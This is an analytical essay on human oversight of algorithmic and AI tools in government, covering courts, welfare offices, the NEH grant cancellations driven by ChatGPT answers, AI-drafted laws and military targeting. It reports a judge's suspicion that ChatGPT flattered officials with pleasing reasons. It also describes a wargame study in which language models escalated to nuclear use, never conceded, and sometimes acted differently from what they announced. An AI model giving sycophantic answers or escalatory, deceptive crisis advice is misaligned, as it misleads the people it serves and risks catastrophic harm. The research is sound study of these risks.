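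Governments could also use the bail result to argue for restricting officials' right to overrule algorithms. A court could let only the best tenth of judges overrule the algorithm and require the rest to follow its advice. Angelova and colleagues suggest that an organisation that can't teach its least skilled decision-makers should look for ways to constrain them. Such limits are reasonable where a court can find out within months whether defendants came back for trial, and where each judge handles enough cases to have a record. A finance minister signs about one budget a year, which is too few for a comparable study to show whether her overrides help.

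### Reasons, time and blame

How much work it takes to overrule a tool depends on the rules for using it. In Poland, a caseworker could accept the software's result without explanation but had to justify changing it. According to AlgorithmWatch, most staff lacked the time to consider each case in detail and feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. Accepting the result therefore took less effort and carried less risk.

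Britain's Home Office uses a tool that recommends action on immigration cases. Officials have to write an explanation if they reject a recommendation but not if they accept it, according to documents that the campaign group Privacy International obtained in 2024. Similarly, call workers in Allegheny County needed a supervisor's approval to leave a highest-risk case uninvestigated, but not to investigate it. An early analysis, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), found that workers resisted wrong scores even when this rule applied. A later paper, which used a stronger statistical method, found that workers had a slight tendency to give in when the software wrongly required approval.

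Requiring officials to give reasons doesn't always stop them from overruling an algorithm. Swedish caseworkers departed from a recommendation of job-search help 3,161 times in the data Rambjer studied, even though they had to record a reason each time. Many had an easy reason to give, such as that the person was about to start a job.

In some places, a recommendation protects the official who follows it. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not in others. When the recommendation was lenient, judges made lenient decisions 40 per cent more often in borderline cases. Albright thinks judges found it less risky to release someone when they could point to the recommendation if that person later committed a violent crime. Carl Shulman similarly predicts that politicians would use a trusted AI adviser's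 recommendations to protect themselves from blame. If Albright is right, this protection made judges more willing to make decisions they would otherwise have avoided, which a government might welcome.

In Spain, Eticas found it unclear whether the officer or the system was responsible for a woman's level of protection. Sanz Gallardo thinks the score also anchors officers, so that they interpret everything else in light of the first number they see. Each risk level already comes with a set of police measures, so an officer who rejects the score has more to work out than one who accepts it.

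Police have good reason to worry about low scores. Of 247 women killed after a police assessment, 55 had been scored as low or negligible risk, according to an analysis that Sanz Gallardo cites. This doesn't show how often officers would have done better without the tool. Killings are rare, and any method that sorts hundreds of thousands of cases will rate some future victims too low. The Spanish government announced a major overhaul of the tool in January 2025 (The New York Times, *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism*, 2025). The new version drops the "no risk" category and requires police to add information about each woman's circumstances.

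### How to tell good advice from habit

An agency with a low override rate could find out whether officials accept recommendations because the tool is good, because refusing is burdensome, or out of habit. This would require data that few agencies now collect. For a random sample of cases, the agency could ask officials to record their own decisions before they see the recommendation. It could insert wrong recommendations into practice cases, or into real ones that a second official checks before anyone acts. It could also make refusing easier for a randomly chosen half of the staff, for instance by giving them more time or no longer requiring written reasons.

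| Why officials accept the advice | Their own answers, given first | Planted errors | When refusing gets easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool is good and they check it | Mostly match the tool | They catch many | The rate barely changes |
| Refusing is costly | Often differ | They notice but often accept | The rate rises |
| Habit | Often differ | They miss most | The rate barely changes |

These are the patterns one would expect, and real offices would probably show a mixture of them. The Allegheny fault was accidental, but it worked like a set of planted errors. Workload can also help explain the patterns. If officials overrule the algorithm less often on busy days than on quiet ones, lack of time is part of the reason. Eticas cites a suggestion that Spanish officers question the score less when they have more cases.

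If a finance ministry's staff wrote one department's budget without AI each year, the ministry would be running the first of these tests. Someone could also occasionally put a wrong figure into a practice draft, though the ministry would have to accept that some staff might look bad.

### What the law asks of the human

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to disregard or reverse a system's output. It also requires developers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. Most of these rules were due to start in August 2026 under the Act, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. For systems that public authorities already use, the Act's deadline is August 2030.

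Poland's tool would have met much of this standard. Caseworkers could change the result on the screen, and the law left the decision to them. But they had little time, feared their supervisors and could not see the formula. The Act requires that overseers understand a system, which might have helped with the formula, and that agencies give them the necessary training, authority and support. It doesn't require an agency to show that its staff ever catch an error. It also doesn't treat all government uses alike. Its list of high-risk uses includes tools for policing, migration and access to benefits, but not software that drafts a national budget.

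European data-protection law limits decisions that a machine makes by itself about a person. SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness, argued that it only supplied a score and that the bank made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice looked at what happens in practice and held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal.

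On this reasoning, an agency can't escape the rules just by having someone click "accept", and its override rate becomes evidence about who decides. A job centre that follows a score 99 times in 100 would struggle to claim that its staff make the decisions. It might answer that they agree with the score after proper consideration, and the data described above would then matter in court. An agency might also encourage a few pointless overrides so that its decisions still count as human ones. The ruling protects people whose personal data a system processes, so it would do little about an AI adviser that recommends cutting road repairs.

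An April 2025 memo from the White House budget office sets stricter rules for American federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, monitor it, train the people who operate it, provide suitable human oversight and offer people a way to appeal. They had a year to comply, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements. Agencies could learn from this testing and monitoring whether oversight works, if they tested the staff together with the software. The memo doesn't cover states, cities and counties, which run most American bail courts and child-protection hotlines.

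### Does human oversight only make the tools look safe?

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks many laws requiring human oversight of them do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask, because they defer to bad advice and overrule good advice. He also argued that the policies, by promising a human check, make it acceptable to adopt tools that are too unreliable or controversial to use without one. If something goes wrong, the agency can blame the official using the tool, who had little real power over it.

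Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency. Before adopting a tool, the agency would have to justify using an algorithm for that decision at all and show with evidence that the planned form of human oversight works. The public and its representatives could then review the agency's case and reject it.

The studies support much of his first criticism. By the researchers' measures, most of the bail judges and Swedish caseworkers made decisions worse, and the Polish staff hardly ever used their power to overrule the algorithm. The best reply comes from Allegheny County, where the software went into use with a fault that the county discovered only some time later. Until then, the call workers were the only safeguard against wrong scores, and they worked reasonably well. A review before adoption examines a tool once, under conditions the reviewers thought of, while the official sees every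 case. Removing the official because she is usually worse than the algorithm would also remove the person most likely to notice when it breaks.

Green could accept this, since his proposal keeps human oversight wherever there is evidence for it. But that evidence may become outdated as an agency loses staff who learned the job before it adopted the tool, so the agency would have to repeat the test every few years.

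His second criticism is harder to test, because nobody knows which tools governments would have rejected without the promise of a human check. In Poland, critics challenged the tool despite that promise. The national audit office found it ineffective and potentially discriminatory, the human rights commissioner took it to court, and in 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that parliament, not a minister, should have decided what personal data it used. In a survey of 327 job offices, 44.6 per cent had reported that it did not help them to assist people better, according to gov.pl's *Faster help from the employment office* (2019). Caseworkers had almost never overruled the tool, but the government abolished it after five years, under pressure from auditors, judges and campaigners.

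## Case reports: language models in ministries, parliaments and spending decisions

In Poland, parliament had to pass a law and a ministry had to build a formula before job centres could use software to sort the unemployed. An official with access to a language model can sort almost anything by typing a question, without colleagues knowing. Few agencies record such use, so the evidence comes from individual cases. The best-documented case is American, because a court made the government hand over its emails and spreadsheets.

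### One question about 1,160 grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that pays for research, books, archives and museum projects. In early April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over $100 million. *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026), the judge's ruling in the resulting lawsuits, describes how officials chose which grants to cancel.

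Normally, outside specialists review each application, staff and a council of private citizens make recommendations, and the agency's chair decides. Chairs have accepted the council's recommendations more than 90 per cent of the time. The agency very rarely cancelled grants. One senior official could remember only "a couple" of cancellations in about twenty years, and in the examples he gave, the recipients had broken the terms of their grants.

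After taking office in January 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to end grants that promoted diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). A later order required them to review their grants within 30 days, in consultation with the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), an office he had set up to cut spending. Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) rated each recent grant's connection to the banned subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. On 12 March two DOGE officials, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met NEH's leaders. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or managed grants before.

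Fox wanted to find more grants to cancel among those that staff had marked "not applicable". He gave ChatGPT the short description of each project from the agency's spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to answer factually in under 120 characters, with a yes or no and then a brief explanation. He did not define DEI, and he later testified that he didn't know how ChatGPT understood the term. Neither man read the grant applications.

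ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry changed city building codes, for repairs to a Dutch colonial house in Albany, and for old radio recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra. It also answered yes for an edition of ancient Roman laws, on the grounds that the project "contributes to understanding Roman history and law".

McMahon suspects that ChatGPT inferred what the officials wanted and gave reasons to please them. That is possible, since models often agree with their users, but nobody tested it in court. The wording of the question may be enough to explain the answers, because nearly any humanities project relates "at all" to culture or identity, and the model had no definition that would exclude any.

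### The official who could not refuse

The law gave the agency's chair power over these grants, and Michael McDonald held that post temporarily. Nobody told him that ChatGPT had written many of the reasons on the list, and he testified that he didn't think AI was a suitable tool for the job. On 31 March Fox wrote to him, "We're getting pressure from the top on this". Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had applied no such pressure and that the message was a tactic to speed things up.

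The next day McDonald asked Fox to spare the projects whose stated reason showed no connection to DEI, adding that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected the request. DOGE staff then drafted the cancellation notices, typed McDonald's signature under them and sent them from addresses outside the agency. The lists of grants to cancel had about 1,477 entries, and only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived.

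McDonald testified that he had been "the final decider". The judge did not accept this, partly because McDonald couldn't explain why the list kept some grants and dropped others. She called his signature a "fig leaf". In the terms used earlier, he had formal authority but could not understand or refuse the selection.

It is less clear how much ChatGPT itself decided. Government lawyers could not name one grant that Fox had saved because he disagreed with a yes from ChatGPT, so a yes led to cancellation almost by default, and the one person who objected failed to stop it. But a no gave little protection. McMahon counts 1,057 cancelled grants that carried a DEI label. Roughly 400 others were cancelled without one, apparently because the previous administration had awarded them. If ChatGPT had said no to more grants, many of the same grants would probably have been cancelled anyway.

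Officials could also have done something similar without a language model. Fox had already searched the descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "equality". The National Institutes of Health, the National Science Foundation and other agencies cut hundreds of awards to University of California researchers by searching for terms like "health equity", according to Higher Ed Dive's *Week in review*. ChatGPT added a written reason for each grant in the language of the president's order, which made a crude sort look like a review of individual projects.

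Power therefore passed from the agency's chair to Fox and Cavanaugh. Using AI made the transfer easier because they no longer needed staff who knew the subject and might have objected.

DOGE worked this way mainly for speed. Cavanaugh said that it tried to act quickly so that government employees could not stall. The method saved little time, because the spreadsheet had about 1,160 descriptions, and two people could have read them all in a little over a week at five minutes per description. Savings also mattered. According to the American Historical Association's *Statement of undisputed material facts* (2026), which sets out the plaintiffs' version of events, Cavanaugh reported total savings to DOGE's leaders every week. The case did not involve a rival state.

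### Who answers for the AI's answers

On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled the cancellations unlawful for three reasons. They punished grant-holders for viewpoints the government disliked, which violates the First Amendment. They sorted projects by race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics. And Congress had given DOGE no authority over the agency's grants. Collins (2026) reports in *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* that the government had argued it was lawfully carrying out the president's directives and reducing spending.

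The government's lawyers also argued that any sorting by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing. McMahon answered that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool, written the question and adopted the answers, and Fox had testified that he agreed with several of them. She compared the government to a lawyer who files invented citations and blames the software. Ben Green worries that agencies will blame the human operator when a tool fails, but in this case the government blamed the tool, and the court rejected that argument.

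The ruling makes officials responsible for AI output they adopt but sets no standard for how carefully they must check it. The plaintiffs had also claimed that cancelling grants without considering each one was arbitrary and therefore illegal under American administrative law. McMahon did not decide that claim, which would matter most to ministries that use AI carelessly but for lawful purposes. If McDonald himself had asked ChatGPT a lawful question and signed whatever it produced, her findings on free speech and on DOGE's authority would not have applied to him.

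The reversal was slow and incomplete. Grant-holders sued in May 2025, and in July the judge temporarily stopped the government from giving the money to anyone else. She did not yet know about ChatGPT. The government had handed over 27 documents as the full record of its decision, and none of them mentioned ChatGPT. In January 2026, after she ordered a proper search, the government produced about 3,700 more.

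The notices had been in force for 13 months when the final ruling cancelled them. By then some scholars had taken leave from their jobs, as their grants required, and lost the income. The ruling did not order the government to pay. The government appealed on 6 July 2026, and the appeal was still pending in August, when the judge set aside 2.5 per cent of the money for possible legal fees (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*). The court was due to hear the scholarly associations' separate appeal, over closed offices and abolished programmes, on 29 May (ACLS's *Federal judge rules to restore national endowment of the arts funding*, 2026).

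### Reading what the public wrote

The British government uses a language model for a similar sorting task, with more checking and lower stakes. Its tool, Consult, groups responses to public consultations by theme. For a review of the water industry, it sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results.

Twenty-two hours is about a second and a half per response, so the experts can't have read them all. If they spent two minutes on each one they looked at, they read about 660, or 1.3 per cent. A random sample of that size would almost certainly reveal any mistake that affected one response in a hundred, but it would probably miss a rare but important point. If only three people had reported a particular danger in the water supply, the chance that the sample included any of their responses would be about 4 per cent.

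Consult informs officials and does not recommend a policy. The reviewers could ignore its themes, and anyone who doubts the themes can check the original responses. But ministers rarely read consultation responses, so whoever groups them influences which complaints count as common. Human summarisers had that influence before, but one system may now have it over every consultation in government, with the same blind spots each time. The government could reduce this risk cheaply by having staff sort an occasional consultation by hand and comparing the results.

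Ireland has relied more on limits set in advance. In 2023 its cyber security centre advised public bodies to block generative AI tools by default and allow them only for an approved purpose. National guidelines from 2025 are more permissive but still require human responsibility, and departments set their own limits on what staff may use the tools for. Such limits make it easy to refuse, because nobody has to overrule a particular answer under time pressure, but they can't stop an official from consulting a chatbot on a private phone.

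### AI-written law

AI-written text has reportedly entered a British act of parliament. Someone had to put the words into the bill and both Houses had to pass it, so in principle hundreds of people could have refused. Legislators can strike out a bad clause whoever wrote it. But they may read a clause differently if they know that nobody drafted it with a particular purpose in mind, and they can't tell that from the text.

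A Brazilian case is better documented. In 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a city councillor in Porto Alegre, asked ChatGPT to draft an ordinance that would stop the city from charging residents for replacing stolen water meters. The draft included ideas he hadn't asked for, such as a 30-day deadline for the city to replace a meter. All 36 councillors voted for it. Rosário revealed its origin only after it became law, and said his colleagues would never have put it to a vote if they had known.

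The council kept its legal power, since ChatGPT only made a recommendation. Members didn't repeal the law when they learned of ChatGPT's role in drafting it, which suggests that they liked the content. Even so, they had approved a deadline that no elected person had thought of. This happens with human drafters too, since civil servants and lobbyists write much of what legislators pass. A lobbyist at least has a known client, whom opponents can question about the clause.

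Legislators who draft with AI may also put pressure on their colleagues to use it, even without competition from a foreign rival. If one member can produce fifty amendments in an afternoon, the others have to read them and may turn to AI to keep up, as France has already done with a budget bill.

### Drafting the budget

Ukraine has gone further than most democracies in discussing the use of AI in central government decisions. It has tested AI that reviews the government's decisions, and has raised the idea of having AI draft options for the budget. Ministers can ignore the reviews. The budget options would also be only recommendations, but the AI would decide whatever all the options had in common.

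Ukraine is also the democracy where rivalry should be strongest, because it is at war. Rivalry's link to the budget is indirect, though. A state short of staff may value software that frees people for other work, and a government under attack may accept risks it would reject in peacetime. Those motives are plausible, but the tests do not prove them.

Among the finance ministries of countries at peace, South Korea's has the most specific plans, which are for the budget assistant described earlier. Officials can reject the assistant's proposals, and parliament votes on the budget. The ministry wants to save staff time and money, and hasn't given rivalry with other budget offices as a reason. The assistant is not yet in full use, so there is no record of how often officials reject its proposals.

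### An AI minister and a prime minister's chatbot

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a software system called Diella as a "minister". Diella had begun as an assistant on the government's website. Rama said it would take over public tenders and make them free of corruption. The president's decree, however, made Rama responsible for the virtual minister. He could refuse anything it produced, and the title gave it no power.

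If Diella started awarding tenders, it would be the clearest example here of a government handing over decisions. Whoever set the criteria and maintained the software would then hold much of the power. Someone who would once have bribed a tender committee might try to bribe those people instead, and a single change to the criteria could affect every contract.

In August 2025, Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told a newspaper that he often used ChatGPT and a French chatbot for a second opinion. Critics objected that Swedes had not voted for ChatGPT. His spokesman said he didn't share sensitive information. Kristersson gave up no formal power and could ignore any answer. Outsiders can't tell whether the chatbots changed his mind, and he might not know either.

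His openness made him easier to criticise than ministers who use the same tools quietly. In Britain, New Scientist magazine used a freedom of information request to obtain the ChatGPT conversations of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary. He had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. The questions were harmless, but the request established that a minister's conversations with an AI system can be public records.

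### Which cases become public

| Case | Step reached | Who could refuse | What reversed it | What drove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US humanities grants | Recommending, close to a default when the answer was yes | Two DOGE officials, but not the agency's head | A court, after 13 months; the government appealed | Speed and savings |
| British consultation tool | Informing | Reviewers and ministers | Nothing | Speed and cost |
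| Porto Alegre's ordinance | Recommending | The council, which didn't know | Nothing | Convenience |
| Ukraine's budget options | An idea; would be recommending | Cabinet and parliament | Not yet in use | Unclear; perhaps wartime shortages |
| South Korea's budget assistant | Informing, moving to recommending | Officials and parliament | Not yet in full use | Staff time and savings |
| Albania's "minister" | None by law; deciding, if it awarded tenders | The prime minister | No transfer to reverse | A promise to end corruption |
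| Swedish prime minister | Informing | The prime minister | Nothing | Convenience |

Rivalry between states doesn't clearly explain any of these cases. This is weak evidence against the idea that competitive pressure will erode final control, because most of the cases concern domestic paperwork, where we would expect little such pressure.

The list is also a poor sample. Suppose 1,000 government offices use language models every week. Five cause a scandal, 15 belong to ministers who want publicity, and the other 980 attract no attention. A newspaper reader would hear of 20 offices and conclude that a quarter of all offices using AI had misused it, when only half a per cent had caused a scandal. She would learn nothing about the 980, which might include some that check every answer and some that copy every answer without checking.

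The survey of American federal policymakers mentioned earlier found more than 500 people whose views AI informs, and hardly any of them will ever appear in a case report. Governments publicize their own successes, reporting the hours saved but rarely the errors. Failures become public when someone identifiable loses money and can afford to sue.

The grants case met both conditions, but ChatGPT's role emerged only after a judge rejected the government's first version of the record. An office that used a model to decide which new applications to turn down would leave much less evidence. Most rejected applicants would assume that a person had read their applications, and they would have no cancelled grant to sue over.

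## Armed forces: human decision under direct rivalry

A naval officer in combat may have less than a minute to decide. A missile flying at three times the speed of sound covers about a kilometre a second, so if the ship's radar first detects it 30 kilometres away, the crew has half a minute to identify it and fire. There is a clear enemy, delay can kill the crew, and a captain who had refused a faster tool would look negligent. If competitive pressure can take decisions away from people, it is likely to do so first in war.

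Armed forces handed some firing decisions to machines decades ago. Navies have long had guns that, once switched to automatic, fire at incoming missiles without further human approval. The Israeli Harpy drone could find and destroy enemy radars by itself from the early 1990s, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. Such machines react to a narrow set of signals, so the officer who switches one on has a fair idea of what it will hit. The machines can still make fatal mistakes. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three aircrew. A Pentagon advisory board found that the batteries worked largely automatically and that the army had trained their crews to trust the software. It recommended giving the crews more control.

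### Nuclear launch: the promises and a precedent

Governments have defended human decision-making most firmly for nuclear weapons, at least on paper. The five states that the Nonproliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) have all affirmed that humans should make the decision to use them, and India and Pakistan have made similar statements, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. The association lists no such statement from North Korea or Israel, the other two nuclear-armed states. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In May 2026 the Trump administration repeated the American promise to keep a human in the loop "in all cases".

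These promises differ in scope. Biden and Xi spoke only of the decision to use nuclear weapons, while a joint American, British and French promise from 2022 also covers actions critical to informing that decision. A president may have about ten minutes to respond to a warning of incoming missiles. If the warning came from an AI system that also recommended a response, she would still be making the decision, as Biden and Xi promised, but she might have no way to judge whether the system was right. The main nuclear states have no agreed definitions and are not holding talks on how to put the principle into practice. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from a peace research institute in Stockholm, also finds it unclear what governments mean by human control.

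In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported it as a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. He also knew that the satellite system was new, and the ground radars showed nothing. Petrov could reject the warning because he had evidence from other sources. If an AI system had merged the satellite and radar data into one verdict before he saw them, he would have had less evidence for judging the warning. AI could also help an officer in his position, for example if a second system looked for reasons to doubt the first. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) recommends using AI to strengthen human oversight, while keeping human judgement in the critical decisions.

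The Soviet Union also built the closest precedent for delegating a launch. Perimeter, known in the West as the "dead hand", entered service in the mid-1980s. Soviet leaders could switch it on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and it lost contact with the high command, authority to launch would pass to a few relatively junior officers in a deep bunker. They would decide whether to send up rockets that broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. Designers considered a fully automatic version, but the Soviet Union did not adopt it.

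The Soviet Union wanted Perimeter because its leaders feared that an American strike could kill them within minutes. Defenders of the system argue that it made an accidental war less likely, because leaders who were sure of retaliation could wait to see whether a warning was real. Rendall and colleagues cite Perimeter as a reason to doubt that every nuclear state would keep its promise. They think automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

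### What American policy requires

Governments have made no comparable set of promises about conventional weapons. American policy is in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and updated in 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The directive neither bans such weapons nor requires a human in the loop, though many people believe it does, according to War on the Rocks' *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), by a former Pentagon official whose office rewrote the directive. For some kinds of autonomous weapon, senior officials must conduct two extra reviews, one before development and one before use in the field.

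The directive also requires every weapon to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase with no agreed definition. American diplomats said in 2016 that the phrase is deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances. Just Security reads the directive as not currently authorising any fully autonomous offensive weapons, and knows of no reports that the United States uses them, though the Pentagon hasn't explicitly ruled it out.

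The directive also lets an operator select a group of targets, such as a particular formation of tanks, and leave the weapon to attack members of that group. A brigade might send a swarm of drones after a formation, only for the tanks to scatter to find cover before the drones arrive. If the drones then search for individual tanks nearby, it is unclear whether a person chose those targets.

An enemy can push an army to leave such choices to machines by jamming its radio signals. Suppose jamming stops eight in ten drones that need a pilot throughout, but only two in ten that can finish an attack by themselves. An army that insists on a pilot's control to the last second then needs four times as many drones to score the same number of hits, which few armies would accept for long.

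But they can respond without giving up the choice of target. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian airfields with drones that could carry on after losing their signal, but the pilots had selected the targets first. Russia had gone further a few months earlier by deploying the V2U, a drone that can reportedly find, choose and attack targets without an operator. The American company Anduril's Altius drone can carry out a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each strike.

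### A command for autonomous warfare

The Pentagon's leaders now describe slowness as a greater danger than error. "Our major risk is risk-avoidance," the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wrote in July 2025 (Fox News' *Hegseth tears up red tape, orders Pentagon to begin drone surge*). The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Pentagon, described the spread of military AI as "a race" in its January 2026 strategy. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, to spread autonomous and robotic systems through the armed forces. He said Ukraine showed how fast weapons have to adapt (Army Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026)). The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026) gives an estimate that drones account for about 70 per cent of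 Russian casualties there.

The Pentagon plans to set up the Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, and Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports new deadlines for the preparations. The president can create the command himself, but the Senate would have to confirm its commander, and some of the buying powers Hegseth wants may need a new law (National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*). Support in Congress looks "tenuous", according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. Hegseth's plan mainly concerns which weapons the armed forces buy and how quickly, and does not settle who decides to fire them.

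Purchasing rules can still weaken the habit of refusing. Two days before the announcement, Hegseth signed a memo to speed up the supply of equipment for stopping enemy drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that commanders must now weigh the risk of delay as well as the risk of using the equipment, and that anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force. Polish caseworkers, who also had to justify departing from the software's answer, rarely departed from it. The memo doesn't change the rules for using the equipment in operations.

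The main directive may change soon. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and then review it every year, instead of every ten years as previously required (White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026)). The Senate's armed services committee approved a draft law that would require operators to be able to supervise and stop autonomous weapons, and would ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Pentagon office that would test the weapons faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

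So far, rivalry has changed how fast the United States buys autonomous weapons more than it has changed the written rule on human judgement. But the rule is flexible enough that the Pentagon could give machines far more of the decision without rewriting it.

### Twenty seconds per target

An AI system that only recommends targets leaves the decision to people, but they may spend very little time on it. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that, according to six Israeli intelligence officers, a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war in Gaza. One officer said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man, although the army knew that the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

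The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The officers spoke anonymously, and settling the dispute would require the army's own records.

If the officers are right, a shortage of analysts doesn't fully explain the 20-second checks. Twenty analysts could have spent ten minutes on each of the 37,000 names in about 39 eight-hour days. Hamas also had no faster targeting system that the army needed to match. The officers said their superiors kept demanding more targets. Their account is therefore good evidence that an army at war can reduce human checking to a formality, but weak evidence that a rival's use of AI was the cause.

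The American army has also aimed for speed. Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, described in 2024 how its 18th Airborne Corps uses Maven, software that combines battlefield data and uses AI to spot possible targets. In exercises, a cell of about 20 people roughly matched the work of some 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps wanted to be able to choose or dismiss 1,000 targets an hour. If each of the 20 people decided alone, they would have 72 seconds per target. That may be enough to confirm a tank in an open field, but it is very little time to work out whether a man in a house is a fighter.

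Directive 3000.09 may do little about such systems. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that officials still apply the directive's main category to the drone or missile, although software now does much of the work before anyone fires. A rule that a person must approve each strike can be met with a two-second review. A minimum review time, or regular tests that plant wrong targets in practice data, would better show whether people are deciding.

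### The rules that Geneva began to draft

Most governments want new international law on autonomous weapons. In November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, blinding lasers and other arms, held their seventh review conference in Geneva. A group of government experts had already agreed on elements of possible rules (News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026)). On 21 November the conference gave the experts two more years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be binding (News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026)).

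A majority wanted binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop". The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, citing Reuters, also lists Israel among the opponents, who argued that the existing laws of war are enough. The convention works by consensus, so a few states could block what about 100 others supported. The conference left open whether the rules would be binding and which weapons they would ban.

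The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly, or whose effects nobody can predict. For other autonomous weapons, it proposes limits on the kinds of target, the area and how long the weapon operates, along with an effective way to deactivate it. Under such rules, people would still make the important decisions, but earlier. Instead of approving each attack, a commander would decide beforehand, for example, that a weapon could attack only tanks in one valley for the next two hours.

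The resistance of leading military powers fits the theory that competitive pressure erodes human control, since they have the most to lose from limits that rivals might evade. Ukraine fits less well. It is fighting the largest drone war in history, yet it was among the states that supported or were willing to accept a binding protocol, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua. A protocol that everyone joined would restrict Russia too. Ukraine may also have found it easy to support a protocol it expected Russia to block.

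### Advisers that never backed down

In a crisis, leaders might ask an AI adviser what to do as well as which targets to strike. To test how language models behave in such a situation, Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear superpowers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the crisis, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it would do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The two sides moved at the same time, with options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a choice with a more aggressive one without telling the opponent.

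In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear war broke out three times, once because a model chose it and twice because an accident escalated a lesser attack. No model ever chose any of the eight options for giving something up, which ranged from a minimal concession to surrender. When one side made a nuclear move, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

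Deadlines seemed to make a large difference. Against the other two models, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost all four games without a deadline. It won six of the eight games with a deadline, because it became willing to escalate sharply as defeat approached. There were few games, and those with deadlines also had different scenarios, so Payne can't be sure the deadlines were responsible.

The rules of the game explain part of the aggression. A side gained territory by escalating further than its opponent, and won outright if it gained enough. The instructions described one leader as anxious about looking weak and the other as fond of dramatic gestures. A model that played to win had good reason to escalate, and its behaviour in a game is weak evidence of what it would advise if it believed that millions of people might die. No humans played the same game, but Payne cites an earlier experiment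 by Lamparth and colleagues in which models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Newer models have replaced the three he tested.

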